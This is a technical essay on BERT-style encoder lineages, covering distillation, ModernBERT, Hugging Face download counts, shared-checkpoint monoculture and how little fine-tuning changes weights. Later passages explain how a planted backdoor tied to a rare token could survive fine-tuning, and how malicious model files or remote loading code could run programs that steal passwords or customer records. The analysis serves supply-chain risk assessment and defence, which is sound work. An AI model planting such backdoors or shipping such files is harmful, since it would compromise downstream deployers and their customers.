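DistilBERT, which Hugging Face released in 2019, combines this loss with masked language modelling and a term that aligns the student's vectors with the teacher's. Its six layers started as copies of every second layer of BERT-base, so it inherits BERT's weights as well as its behaviour.

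Wang, Wei and colleagues (2020), in *MiniLM*, instead trained the student to match the attention in the teacher's last layer. For the eight-token message about the loan, each attention head produces an 8 × 8 table of the shares $a_{ij}$. The table has the same size however long the vectors are, which makes a narrow student directly comparable with a wide teacher, provided both have the same number of heads. The first part of the loss is

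$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{AT}} = \frac{1}{m\,n}\sum_{r=1}^{m}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\,\sum_{j=1}^{n} a^{T}_{r,ij}\,\log\frac{a^{T}_{r,ij}}{a^{S}_{r,ij}}\right]$$

Here $m$ is the number of heads, $n$ the number of tokens, and $a_{r,ij}$ the share $a_{ij}$ in head $r$, with $T$ for the teacher and $S$ for the student. The part in brackets measures how far the student's row for token $i$ is from the teacher's, and is zero when they are identical. The second part, $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{VR}}$, makes the same comparison on a table of similarities between value vectors:

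$$\mathrm{VR}_r = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{V_r V_r^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right), \qquad \mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{AT}} + \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{VR}}$$

Leaving out the second part lowered a six-layer student's score by 1.4 points on SQuAD 2.0 and 1.3 on MNLI.

A six-layer MiniLM with 66 million parameters, distilled from BERT-base, ran twice as fast as BERT-base and scored 84.0 on MNLI, against 84.5 for BERT-base and 79.0 for DistilBERT. The lead over DistilBERT is probably overstated, because Wang and colleagues took the 79.0 from DistilBERT's original paper, and *Seq vs Seq* (Weller, Ricci and colleagues, 2025) later reported 82.7 for the same model.

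### Continued pretraining on a domain or a language

To adapt BERT to text unlike Wikipedia, such as hospital notes, a developer can continue masked language modelling on text from the new field before fine-tuning. BioBERT (2019) is BERT-base with further training on biomedical abstracts and articles. Emily Alsentzer and colleagues then trained BioBERT further on notes from an American hospital, so their clinical model is Google's original checkpoint after two rounds of further training. Both models kept BERT's vocabulary, which splits many medical terms into pieces.

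The alternative is to train from scratch with a vocabulary made for the field. Microsoft researchers reported in 2020 that this worked better for biomedicine, but more recent evidence favours further training of an existing model. *Legal Domain Adaptation of Modern BERT Models* (2026) compared the two approaches on American legal text, and the model trained from scratch with a legal vocabulary did not match a ModernBERT checkpoint given further training. The ModernBERT checkpoint had a large advantage because it had already been trained on two trillion tokens.

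*Beyond IceBERT* (2026) reports a controlled test of the same choice for Icelandic. Starting from existing weights was never significantly worse than training from scratch on the same Icelandic text. For base-size and larger models, it was also not significantly worse on four tasks than training from scratch on four times as much text. This doesn't prove that there is no difference, but starting from existing weights is fairly clearly the practical choice for a language with little text, though it makes another model dependent on someone else's checkpoint.

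A descendant can also keep abilities that its own training never exercised. *moBERTo* (2026) continued training the English ModernBERT in Portuguese on inputs of at most 1,024 tokens. On a test of finding long documents, the new model scored 0.629 at 4,096 tokens and 0.617 at 8,192, while the original ModernBERT fell to 0.287 in Portuguese at 8,192. A further training phase on long texts brought no consistent improvement, so the ability to handle long input came largely from the parent. Nothing in continued training limits this inheritance to useful abilities.

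### Sentence embeddings

To find similar messages with plain BERT, the bank would have to run every pair through the encoder together, which is about 50 million runs for 10,000 messages. Sentence-BERT (2019), by Nils Reimers and Iryna Gurevych, encodes each text once and compares the resulting vectors, which takes seconds. BERT's vectors work poorly for this comparison without further training, so Reimers and Gurevych fine-tuned the encoder on pairs of sentences with labels such as "contradicts" or "follows from".

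Later sentence encoders mostly learn from pairs that belong together, such as a question and its answer. Suppose a batch has $N$ pairs, with vectors $u_i$ and $v_i$ for the two halves of pair $i$. The contrastive loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp\big(s\cos(u_i,v_i)\big)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp\big(s\cos(u_i,v_j)\big)}$$

where $\cos$ is the cosine of the angle between two vectors and $s$ is a fixed scaling factor. Training pulls the true partners together and pushes every other combination in the batch apart. Nobody has to label the wrong pairs, so the method can use anything that comes in twos, including a Reddit comment and its reply. The vector for a text is commonly the average of its token vectors, with no special role for [CLS].

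### The ancestry of all-MiniLM-L6-v2

The small sentence encoder all-MiniLM-L6-v2, which turns a text into 384 numbers, shows how quickly a family tree becomes hard to follow. Sentence Transformers' *Pretrained Models* page recommends it as five times faster than the library's best general-purpose model.

The last step of its history is the best documented. The model card, as reproduced on Hugging Face's *all MiniLM L6 v2* page, lists the starting checkpoint, "nreimers/MiniLM-L6-H384-uncased", the contrastive loss and a collection of 1,170,060,424 training pairs. About 726 million of them are Reddit comments, according to Interfaze's *All MiniLM L6 V2*, a vendor's copy of the card. Training ran for 100,000 steps of 1,024 pairs, or about 102 million pairs, so the model was trained on less than a tenth of the collection. Training inputs were limited to 128 tokens, while the finished model accepts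 256 by default.

The Hugging Face card for the six-layer *MiniLM* describes it in one sentence, as Microsoft's twelve-layer MiniLM with only every second layer kept. The card doesn't specify whether those are the odd or even layers, or whether any training followed. (The card for a three-layer sister model does list its layers, which are 3, 7 and 11.) The weights of the six- and twelve-layer models are public, so anyone could settle this by comparing them. Wang and colleagues also describe a six-layer model of the same shape, but they made theirs by distillation, so their scores for it don't apply here.

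The twelve-layer MiniLM model has 33 million parameters. Its teacher, according to Hugging Face's *MiniLM* card, was an "in-house pre-trained UniLM v2 model in BERT-Base size", although most of the experiments in the MiniLM paper use BERT-base as the teacher. UniLM v2 is a Microsoft design that Bao, Dong and colleagues (2020), in *UniLMv2*, trained both to encode text and to generate it. Wang and colleagues list the teacher's training sources, about 160 GB of text similar to RoBERTa's, but neither they nor the card point to a public copy of its weights.

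| Checkpoint | How its makers produced it | Undocumented |
|---|---|---|
| all-MiniLM-L6-v2 | Contrastive training of the six-layer MiniLM | Which pairs the training run drew |
| Six-layer MiniLM | Removal of half the layers of Microsoft's MiniLM | Which layers remain; whether any training followed |
| Microsoft's twelve-layer MiniLM | Distillation from an in-house teacher | Which exact weights served as the teacher |
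| In-house teacher | Pretraining on about 160 GB of text | The published weights, if any; whether it started from an earlier model |

The official repository page for *all-MiniLM-L6-v2* tags the model "bert", which is correct for its architecture, but nothing in these documents connects its weights to Google's. Someone using an inventory that lists the model under BERT could therefore look for inherited problems in Google's weights instead of in the file they would come from, which outsiders may never have seen.

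### Multilingual encoders

XLM-R, which Facebook released in 2019, applied RoBERTa's training method to web text in 100 languages. It needs a large vocabulary to cover so many scripts. In the base version, the embeddings for its 250,000 tokens use 192 million parameters, compared with 85 million for the twelve layers. Microsoft distilled this version into a multilingual MiniLM with 96 million parameters in the embeddings and 21 million in the layers. Microsoft warns in the model card that the MiniLM combines BERT's architecture with XLM-R's tokenizer, so software that selects a tokenizer based on the architecture will select the wrong one.

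Developers often fine-tune these models in English and use them in other languages. In the MiniLM paper, XLM-R's base version scored 84.6% in English, 76.8% in German and 65.2% in Swahili on a multilingual version of MNLI.

*mmBERT* (Marone, Weller and colleagues, 2025) extended coverage to more than 1,800 languages, using three trillion tokens of training text. Most of those languages have very little text, and repeating it throughout training would bring diminishing returns, so Marone and colleagues added over 1,700 of them only in the final phase, when the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) falls towards zero. They report that this greatly improved results in those languages. The tokenizer comes from Google's text-generating model Gemma 2.

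### ModernBERT and the encoders after it

For several years, researchers improved text-generating models and left encoders mostly alone. ModernBERT, which the companies Answer.AI and LightOn released with academic partners in December 2024, applied those improvements to an encoder. The most visible change is the maximum input, which rose from 512 tokens to 8,192.

BERT has a learned vector for each of 512 positions and simply has nothing for position 513. ModernBERT uses rotary position embeddings (RoPE), which rotate each query and key by an angle proportional to its position. If $R_i$ is the rotation for position $i$, then

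$$(R_i q_i)\cdot(R_j k_j) = q_i \cdot (R_{j-i}\, k_j)$$

The score therefore depends on the distance $j-i$ and the content of the tokens, and no table of positions limits the input length. A model still has to train on long texts to use them well, so ModernBERT's training ended with a phase at the full length.

Longer inputs also take more computation. If every token attends to every other, an input of 8,192 tokens needs about 67 million scores per attention head. Two out of every three layers in ModernBERT limit each token to a window of 128 neighbours, which reduces this to about one million in those layers. The remaining layers still attend to the whole text. ModernBERT also skips the filler tokens that older models add to short texts in a batch, and uses FlashAttention, which computes the same attention while moving less data in memory.

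The training text grew to two trillion tokens of English and code. *A Diversity Diet for a Healthier Model* (2026) puts the original training at 1,879 hours on Nvidia's H100 chips for the base model and 4,076 for the large one. Several other teams released redesigned encoders within the following year:

| Model | Released | Parameters | Longest input, in tokens | Training text | Tokenizer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
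| ModernBERT | December 2024 | 150 and 395 million | 8,192 | 2 trillion tokens, English and code; not public | Byte-level BPE, 50,000 |
| NeoBERT | February 2025 | 250 million | 4,096 | 2.1 trillion tokens of English web text | WordPiece, 30,000, as in BERT |
| EuroBERT | March 2025 | 210 million to 2.1 billion | 8,192 | 5 trillion tokens in 15 languages, with code and mathematics | Llama 3's, 128,000 |
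| Ettin | July 2025 | 17 million to 1 billion | About 8,000 | 2 trillion tokens, English and code; public | ModernBERT's |
| mmBERT | September 2025 | 140 and 307 million | 8,192 | 3 trillion tokens in over 1,800 languages | Gemma 2's, 256,000 |

Many of the encoders released so far in 2026 adapt ModernBERT to another language. *MoganBERT-TR* (2026), which introduces a Turkish one, calls the architecture the de facto basis for such adaptations. *Polish ModernBERT* (2026) presents four Polish models, two for 512 tokens and two for 8,192, with better average results over 30 tasks than earlier Polish encoders. The Turkish model was trained from scratch, so unlike moBERTo it has ModernBERT's design but not its weights, a difference that the names alone don't show.

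A few projects depart further from the pattern. *Avey-B* (2026) builds a bidirectional encoder without transformer attention, *NeoMME* (2026) extends encoders beyond text, and *ModernELECTRA* (2026) returns to replaced-token detection to train small models for both classification and embedding.

### DeBERTaV3 and ModernBERT on the same text

ModernBERT's makers reported better results than DeBERTaV3 on several tests, but they didn't publish their training text. The improvement could have come from the text and not the design. Antoun, Sagot and Seddah (2025), in *ModernBERT or DeBERTaV3?*, tested this in French, where a RoBERTa-style and a DeBERTaV3-style model already existed with the same public training text of 275 billion tokens. They trained a base-size ModernBERT on that text with the same tokenizer as the DeBERTaV3 model, and fine-tuned every model five times per task:

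| Task | RoBERTa design | DeBERTaV3 design | ModernBERT design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding names | 91.99 | 93.40 | 92.03 |
| Answering questions | 80.39 | 83.04 | 81.34 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 81.75 | 84.82 | 83.28 |

The older DeBERTaV3 design scored higher than ModernBERT on every task, although it trained on one pass over the text and ModernBERT on about three. ModernBERT used much less compute, about 1,300 GPU-hours for a trillion tokens against 2,700 for DeBERTaV3's 275 billion, or roughly a seventh as much per token. Antoun and colleagues point out that much of this difference comes from engineering that nobody had yet added to DeBERTa. ModernBERT was also less stable to fine-tune, and some of its question-answering runs failed to converge.

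This is good evidence that ModernBERT's published lead came partly from its data. It is weaker evidence about architecture, because the DeBERTaV3 model trained with replaced-token detection and ModernBERT with masked language modelling, and the experiment can't separate the effect of architecture from that of the training objective. Antoun and colleagues also trained a ModernBERT on a larger, cleaner French collection, which raised the last score in the table by only 0.4. They suspect the tests are close to saturation.

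### Encoders and text generators under equal conditions

Decoders are models that generate text. They are trained to predict the next token from the earlier ones, a task called causal language modelling. Decoders get far more money and attention than encoders, so converting a decoder into an encoder is an attractive alternative to training an encoder from scratch.

Weller and colleagues built Ettin to test this. It pairs an encoder with a decoder at each of six sizes. Both models in a pair have the same layer dimensions and see the same training text in the same order, so they differ only in training task and direction of attention. The 150-million-parameter encoder scored 89.2 on MNLI, against 89.1 for ModernBERT, so training on public data can reproduce ModernBERT's results. Encoders did better at classification and search, and decoders at generation. They then trained the decoders on the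 encoder's task for another 50 billion tokens, but an ordinary encoder with 400 million parameters still beat a converted decoder with a billion on MNLI.

*Should We Still Pretrain Encoders with Masked Language Modeling?* seems to reach the opposite conclusion. Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2025) trained 38 models of 210 million to a billion parameters and ran over 15,000 fine-tunings. Masked language modelling alone beat causal language modelling alone at text classification and question answering, but causal models matched or beat masked ones at labelling single tokens. With a fixed training budget, using the first quarter for causal training and the rest for masked training reliably beat masked training throughout. Continuing a finished causal model with masked training also worked better than giving a finished masked model the same number of extra steps.

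The two results may differ partly because the conversions differed in relative length. Ettin's decoders had two trillion tokens of causal training, and the conversion added only 2.5% to that, which may be too little. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues trained their models on 100 billion tokens and then on up to 52 billion more, so masked training made up as much as about a third of the total. The baselines also differ. Ettin's converted decoder is compared with a fully trained encoder, and Gisserot-Boukhlef's with an encoder that had the same total training. Neither study tests a long conversion of a decoder already trained on trillions of tokens.

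Encoder developers have started to train with causal language modelling first and then masked language modelling. MoganBert-TR was trained this way, and *A Causal Language Modeling Detour Improves Encoder Continued Pretraining* (2026) applies the same sequence to existing English and French ModernBERT checkpoints.

### Embedding models with other ancestors

Some developers build an encoder from a finished decoder instead of pretraining one from scratch. LLM2Vec lets the decoder attend to later tokens, trains it briefly on masked tokens and then applies contrastive training. *NeoMME* lists newer conversions, including LFM2.5-Encoder and BidirLM. Several widely known embedding models also started as text generators. E5-Mistral and NV-Embed come from Mistral 7B, and Alibaba's Qwen3 Embedding models come from Qwen3.

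An encoder built from a text generator such as Mistral 7B shares weights with chatbots and other text generators that start from the same checkpoint, but not with BERT, RoBERTa or MiniLM. A flaw in Mistral 7B's weights could therefore affect both a search index and a chatbot.

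## How many systems share a checkpoint, and what fine-tuning leaves unchanged

Nobody keeps a register of which systems use which checkpoint. A bank that fine-tunes BERT to sort complaints has no reason to announce it, and its customers can't tell. The best public substitute is the set of download counts on Hugging Face, the main model hub. These suggest heavy reliance on a few old encoders, but they are a poor measure of how many systems use them. Sharing a checkpoint matters less if fine-tuning removes its flaws.

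### Encoders in the download figures

The most useful count for encoders is in Bourdois's *Model statistics of the 50 most downloaded entities on Hugging Face* (2025). On 1 October 2025 he added up the all-time downloads of the 50 most downloaded publishers, counting a company with several accounts as one publisher. They had 36.5 billion downloads, 80% of the hub's 45.4 billion.

Text encoders accounted for 45% of those 36.5 billion downloads. About half of the encoder downloads were of base checkpoints, and half were of versions already fine-tuned, mostly for comparing sentences. Models that only generate text made up 9.5% of the 36.5 billion. Even if no encoder outside the top 50 were downloaded at all, encoders would account for about 36% of all downloads from the hub.

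BERT made up 64% of Google's downloads, and ALBERT another 3.2%. RoBERTa made up 48.3% of Meta's downloads, while the better-known Llama models made up 9%. The most downloaded account was Sentence Transformers, which publishes all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small encoder whose ancestry is poorly documented. Answer.AI, one of the companies behind ModernBERT, ranked 51st, just outside the sample.

Bourdois sorted the models by the task labels that publishers attach to them, and filled in missing information by hand for the 1,000 most downloaded. These labels don't show what a model was built from, so an embedding model made from Mistral 7B would count as an encoder here. This error is probably small, because models with fewer than 500 million parameters made up 86% of the downloads for which model size was known.

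People still download models from 2018 and 2019 partly because the boom in text generators has also increased the use of encoders, as Bourdois points out in the comments under his article. A system that looks up documents before it answers may use one text generator but three encoders, two to find the documents and one to rank them. Old models also stay in use longer in languages other than English. French developers have had a ModernBERT-style encoder since early 2025, but Bourdois still expected about 10 million downloads that year for CamemBERT, a French model from 2019.

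Some of these popular files may be unmaintained. Sixteen of the 50 publishers are individuals, and only six of those released a new model in 2025. Emily Alsentzer, whose clinical encoder descends from Google's BERT, has published no new models since 2020. She may still answer questions about that encoder, but a hospital that relies on it has no guarantee that she will.

Hugging Face (2026) published newer counts for the whole hub in its spring report and again in August. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026) summarises the August count. Friedman took a separate snapshot of the 3,000 most downloaded models in *Reading Hugging Face's Download Distribution as a Signal About Compute Markets*.

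| Source | Date | Share of downloads |
|---|---|---|
| Bourdois | October 2025 | 50 publishers: 80.2% of the hub's total |
| Hugging Face | March 2026 | 200 models, or 0.01%: 49.6% of the hub's total |
| Friedman | July 2026 | One model, all-MiniLM-L6-v2: 9.1% of the sample; top ten models: 24.8% |
| The AI Wire | August 2026 | 1.5% of models, about 44,000: 99.2% of the hub's total |

According to the August report, all-MiniLM-L6-v2 was downloaded 1.55 billion times in seven months. All Sentence Transformers models together had been downloaded about 3.8 billion times by the previous October. No model published in 2026 reached the top 25 by downloads. Hugging Face's spring report cites research that found interest in a typical open model lasts about six weeks, so these encoders have stayed popular for an unusually long time.

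Company rankings can hide this. Business Standard's *Alibaba's Qwen AI models cross 3 billion downloads, overtake Meta, Google* credits Google with 418 million downloads in 2026, citing Hugging Face. That is about a quarter of what one MiniLM checkpoint received, possibly because the figure covers only Google's main account and BERT has a separate one.

### What a download count records

Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats* explains that the hub counts downloads by requests for particular files, because counting every file in a checkpoint would count one download several times. By default, it usually counts requests for the small configuration file, not the weights. According to a reply in the forum thread *downloadsAllTime decreasing day-over-day for multiple public models*, the count includes requests that fetch this file and requests that only check it.

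Common loading software keeps a local copy of the model and checks with the hub at each start that the copy is current, and each check can count as a download. If the bank restarts its filter every night, it can add 365 downloads a year while transferring the weights once. Programmers also run automated tests on fresh machines, which download the model again each time. Hugging Face acknowledges in its spring report that automated systems inflate the counts of small models. The figure for all-MiniLM-L6-v2 averages about 85 requests a second over seven months, and most of these can't come from developers choosing a model.

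Other practices lower the count. A company may download a checkpoint once, store it on an internal server and build hundreds of systems from that copy. A program that fetches the weights without the counted file adds nothing to the count, according to another forum thread, *Why is the monthly download count for my uploaded models still showing*. We can't reliably convert downloads into a number of systems, because the count can be too high for one checkpoint and too low for another.

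The published figures are also inconsistent. In March, Hugging Face reported that about half of models had fewer than 200 downloads. The August report put the share at 85.6%. The hub had grown from about two million models to nearly three million, but even if every new model had fewer than 200 downloads, the share would have risen only to about two-thirds, so the two reports must have counted differently. Users in the forum thread about falling counters have also seen all-time totals drop from one day to the next, and they couldn't establish why.

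Ancestry is even harder to measure. Publishers can name the checkpoint a model came from, and the hub assembles these declarations into a family tree. Bourdois tried to use these trees to add descendants' downloads to those of their parents, but found that the trees were often incomplete, especially for older models. In the notes to its *Hugging Face* data, the OECD also warns that it can't tell which models derive from others. Stalnaker (2025), in *An Analysis of the Machine Learning Supply Chain on Hugging Face*, examined 760,460 models because so little was known about these relationships. These sources also leave out models that never appear on the hub, such as the bank's filter.

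### Release dates and first-year counts

The AI Wire also reports that thirteen of the 25 most downloaded models "date from 2022", but this is probably an artefact of how Hugging Face stores dates. Its documentation for datasets gives 2 March 2022 as the earliest possible creation date, because the hub began recording creation dates then. The earliest creation date in the list of models released with *Charting and Navigating Hugging Face's Model Atlas* (2025) is the same to the second.

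The effect is visible in *spaces of the week*, Hugging Face's list of featured demonstrations. Several that the company featured in October 2021 have a creation date of 2 March 2022, more than four months later. The thirteen models could therefore come from any year up to 2022, and some are probably much older. All-MiniLM-L6-v2 came out in 2021.

The dataset in *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre et al., 2025) contains 2.2 billion downloads of 851,000 models from the hub, recorded weekly from June 2020 to August 2025. Bourdois's total, only two months later, was 45.4 billion. Part of the gap may come from how downloads were counted. Bourdois writes that Longpre and colleagues count a model's downloads only during the year after its publication, which he thinks favours recent models.

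If he describes the rule correctly, it excludes most of the downloads that matter here. It would leave out CamemBERT's 10 million downloads in 2025, because the model was already more than five years old. The rule makes sense for studying which new releases are gaining users, but it can't measure how many people still depend on an old file. An all-time total overcounts them, because it includes downloads by systems that their owners switched off years ago. The seven-month figure for all-MiniLM-L6-v2 avoids both problems, but it still includes automated requests.

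The two studies do agree that small models dominate. Using Longpre and colleagues' data, Hugging Face reports that the mean size of a downloaded model rose from 827 million parameters in 2023 to 20.8 billion in 2025. A few very large models pulled up the mean, but the median rose only from 326 million to 406 million, around the size of a large encoder.

### The monoculture argument

*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, 2021) observed that almost all the leading language systems of the time came from a few checkpoints, including BERT and RoBERTa, and warned that every model adapted from them could inherit their defects. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* applies this idea to the hub's download figures and describes upstream choices as defaults for everyone downstream.

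The download figures make it very likely that many systems share a checkpoint, but the danger also depends on those systems failing on the same inputs. Suppose two banks each have a complaint filter that gets 10% of messages wrong. Both filters would fail on 1% of messages if their errors were independent, and on 10% if their errors were identical.

When two banks build their filters from the same checkpoint, each filter makes as many mistakes as it would with separate checkpoints, so neither bank would notice the problem by testing its own. But the same customers have trouble at both banks, and someone who finds a wording that gets past one filter can also use it on the other.

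Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) turned this comparison into a measure in *Picking on the Same Person*. For $k$ systems, they divide the rate at which all of them fail the same person by the rate that independent errors would produce:

$$H = \frac{P(\text{all } k \text{ systems fail})}{\prod_{i=1}^{k} P(\text{system } i \text{ fails})}$$

If the errors were independent, $H$ would be 1. The two banks with identical errors have $H = 0.10 / (0.10 \times 0.10) = 10$.

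Their experiments gave mixed support to the monoculture argument. Systems that shared training data reliably failed the same people more often. Sharing a pretrained model had no consistent effect in either language or vision, and the result depended heavily on how the experimenters adapted the model. A shared checkpoint is therefore not enough to show that two systems will fail the same people.

A high $H$ doesn't prove that the shared checkpoint caused it, either, because some messages are ambiguous or full of spelling mistakes and are hard for almost any filter to classify. To isolate the checkpoint's contribution, an experimenter has to compare systems that share a checkpoint with otherwise similar systems that don't.

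*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) models two firms that take turns hiring from the same applicants. Each firm can rank the applicants with a common algorithm or make its own independent, less accurate ranking. If both use the algorithm, the second firm hires the next applicant on the same list, so the same ranking errors can affect both hires. With an independent ranking, the second firm would have a separate assessment of the remaining applicants.

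Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that two firms can make worse hires overall when both choose the same algorithm, even though it is the more accurate option for each firm alone. This can happen without an attack or sudden breakdown. But the result depends on the firms competing for the same people, and two banks don't compete for the same complaint. The general lesson for encoders is that choosing the most accurate checkpoint can be right for every developer individually and still leave the group worse off.

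### Downstream weights as checkpoint plus change

The argument now turns on how much of the checkpoint survives fine-tuning. If $\theta_0$ stands for the checkpoint's weights, the encoder inside downstream system $i$ has the weights

$$\theta_i = \theta_0 + \Delta_i$$

where $\Delta_i$ is the total change that fine-tuning made. For two banks, A and B, that start from the same file, the checkpoint cancels out of the comparison:

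$$\theta_A - \theta_B = \Delta_A - \Delta_B$$

If both changes are small, the two models stay close together.

In the simplest case, $\Delta$ is exactly zero. This happens when the encoder is frozen, and also when developers use all-MiniLM-L6-v2 unchanged, as is normal for an embedding model. all-MiniLM-L6-v2 is the most downloaded encoder, and its users can easily inherit everything in it.

Ordinary fine-tuning does change the weights, but its settings limit how far they can move. Devlin and colleagues recommended two to four passes over the labelled data, with a learning rate between 0.00002 and 0.00005. Adam, the usual training algorithm, adjusts each weight by roughly the learning rate or less at each step. With 10,000 labelled messages, batches of 32 and three passes, the bank's training takes about 938 steps. If the learning rate starts at 0.00002 and falls steadily to zero, a weight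 that moved in the same direction at every step would travel about

$$\tfrac{1}{2} \times 938 \times 0.00002 \approx 0.009$$

Weights in BERT's layers are typically a few hundredths in size, so this would be a noticeable change. But successive steps often point in different directions and partly cancel. If their directions were random, a weight would typically move about 0.00035, or roughly 1% of a weight of 0.04. The true distance should usually lie between these two figures. Weights can move further when the dataset is larger, because training takes more steps.

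In *How Fine Can Fine-Tuning Be?*, Radiya-Dixit and Wang (2020) fine-tuned BERT on several language tasks and found that the weights stayed close to their pretrained values, with the distance varying from layer to layer. They could adapt BERT to a task by training only the most important layers, or by setting selected weights to zero and leaving the rest unchanged. The pretrained checkpoint therefore already contains much of what the fine-tuned model uses.

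Small changes to weights can still make a large difference to the output. To a first approximation, the output vector for a text $x$ changes by

$$h(x;\theta_0+\Delta) - h(x;\theta_0) \approx \sum_k \Delta_k \frac{\partial h(x)}{\partial \theta_k}$$

The effect of fine-tuning on the encoder's output is roughly the sum of the small effects of changing each weight. Fine-tuning adjusts the weights so that these effects push the output in the same useful direction on the training messages, and together they can change the label. On unrelated text, there is less reason for the effects to align, so more of them should cancel out.

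In *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?*, Merchant, Rahimtoroghi and colleagues (2020) examined BERT's vectors directly. One of their methods takes the vectors a layer produces for a set of words in context and measures how similar each pair is, before and after fine-tuning. If the two sets of similarities correlate strongly, the layer has kept its arrangement of meanings, even if every number in the vectors has changed. They also trained small classifiers to extract grammatical information from the vectors, to test whether fine-tuning had erased it.

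Fine-tuning mainly affected the top layers, those nearest the output, and left the linguistic information largely in place. Fine-tuning on MNLI or SQuAD changed the model only shallowly, but training it to parse sentences reorganised most of the layers. The vectors also changed less for sentences unlike the fine-tuning text, as we would expect from the rough argument about cancelling contributions.

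Other experiments tested how little of the model a developer needs to change. Lee, Tang and Lin (2019), in *What Would Elsa Do?*, froze the lower layers, trained only the top quarter, and reached 90% of the quality of full fine-tuning. In *BitFit* (2021), Ben Zaken, Ravfogel and Goldberg trained only the bias terms, the constants that each layer adds to its results. These are less than 0.1% of BERT's parameters, and the rest of the encoder stayed exactly as the publisher had released it. With small or medium-sized datasets, this was competitive with full fine-tuning.

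Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020) took this furthest in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*. Instead of choosing a change for each weight separately, they trained a short list of numbers $z$ and spread it over the whole model with a fixed random matrix $P$:

$$\theta = \theta_0 + P z$$

With only 200 numbers in $z$, RoBERTa reached 90% of its usual performance on a test of whether two sentences mean the same thing. This shows that a task may need very little information beyond what the checkpoint already contains. However, the test has fewer than 4,000 training examples, and harder tasks can need more numbers. The result also doesn't measure how far the weights move. The matrix alters weights throughout the model, so 200 large numbers could move them a long way.

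Full fine-tuning can leave some rows in the encoder's table of starting vectors almost unchanged. Training on a message about a loan adjusts only the rows for the tokens in that message, so if a rare token never appears in the bank's labelled messages, its row receives no correction. Some training settings shrink every weight slightly at each step, but with the figures above and a common setting of 0.01, the row would shrink by less than a hundredth of one percent. The token's final vector may still change, because the layers above the table change. But the bank's messages provide no test of what the token does, and whether a planted backdoor survives depends partly on gaps like this.

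### Different behaviour from the same checkpoint

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) tested whether models fine-tuned from the same checkpoint behave alike. They fine-tuned one BERT checkpoint on MNLI 100 times with the same training examples, varying only the order of the examples and the random starting values of the head.

The 100 models all scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on ordinary MNLI questions. McCoy and colleagues then tested them on sentence pairs that use the same words but don't follow from each other. On pairs with the subject and object swapped, such as "The bank sued the customer" and "The customer sued the bank", accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%. Some models had apparently learned to treat shared words as a sign that one sentence follows from the other, while others had partly learned to use word order.

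*Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (Juneja, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) adds to the evidence that many different solutions fit the training data equally well, and that chance decides which one a particular run finds. The researchers gradually blended the weights of pairs of fine-tuned models. Some pairs worked well at every blend, while others had much higher error partway between the two models. The models fell into groups that blended well internally, and the groups corresponded to different ways of handling unusual sentences. Two models can therefore be separated by a region of higher error even if both started from the same weights and stayed fairly near them.

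This counts against the simple version of the monoculture argument, because a weakness in one bank's filter may be absent from another's. But researchers can't tell from 100 models built on one checkpoint how much of the models' behavior comes from that checkpoint. Measuring that requires several checkpoints that differ only by chance.

For *MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) pretrained BERT-base 25 times with the same text and settings, changing only the random starting weights and the order of the training data. They could then fine-tune models from the same checkpoint or from different ones and count how often two models gave the same answer.

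On most ordinary tests, pairs of models from the same checkpoint agreed only one or two percentage points more often than pairs from different checkpoints. The gap was wider on sentences designed to mislead a model that relies on shared words, where pairs from the same checkpoint agreed 88% of the time and pairs from different checkpoints agreed 82% of the time.

This is probably the most direct evidence on whether a common checkpoint makes errors coincide, and it shows a modest effect. Most of the agreement remained when the models shared no pretrained weights. They still had the same architecture, tokenizer, pretraining text and fine-tuning data, so a bank that switches to another BERT-like model may gain less independence than it expects. The larger gap on misleading sentences is concerning because attackers deliberately choose unusual inputs. But these sentences were not designed to attack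 a particular model, so separate tests are needed to find out whether an adversarial text that fools one model also fools related models.

A checkpoint might also pass on social bias. Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need* with classifiers that guess a person's occupation from an online biography or detect toxic comments. They altered the amount of bias in the pretrained model before fine-tuning, then measured how unequally the finished classifier treated different groups.

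Reducing the checkpoint's bias before fine-tuning did little to make the classifiers fairer. Biases in the fine-tuning data explained the differences between groups better than biases in the checkpoint did. Pretraining still played some part, since simple changes to how often groups and labels occurred together in the fine-tuning data failed to correct a pretrained model. For the bank, buying or building a less biased checkpoint would be a poor substitute for checking its own labelled complaints.

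This reassuring result may not hold for flaws that someone has planted. Biographies mention men and women constantly, so the fine-tuning data contained thousands of examples that could shape how the classifier treats them. But a publisher who wants hidden behaviour to survive can tie it to a token or phrase that the bank's customers almost never use. Fine-tuning on the bank's data is then unlikely to change that behaviour, and the bank's accuracy tests won't reveal it.

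## Attacks through model files, loading code and repository names

Behaviour that a publisher hides in a checkpoint's weights may not survive fine-tuning. An attacker who can get the bank to load a malicious file may not need to change the weights, because some model files can run programs on the computer that opens them. Such a program could steal passwords or customer records before the filter classifies any messages.

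### Loading "bert-base-uncased" by name

Most developers load BERT with one line of Python that passes the name "bert-base-uncased" to Hugging Face's Transformers library. The name refers to the version of BERT-base that ignores the difference between capital and lowercase letters.

The library first looks in the program's working directory for a folder with the model's name and, if there is one, loads it. Otherwise it requests the model from the hub, which redirects the old short name to "google-bert/bert-base-uncased", where "google-bert" is the account. The library uses the latest version unless the developer specifies one. So the bank trusts its own folders, the hub's redirect and everyone who can change files in that account.

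The library next reads the configuration, a short text file that gives the number of layers, the length of the vectors and the type of model. It uses the type to choose which code to run. The library includes the code for BERT, but a configuration can also point to Python files that the publisher supplies. The library should run those files only if the developer has switched on the `trust_remote_code` option. At this step, the bank trusts the library to treat everything else in the configuration as data.

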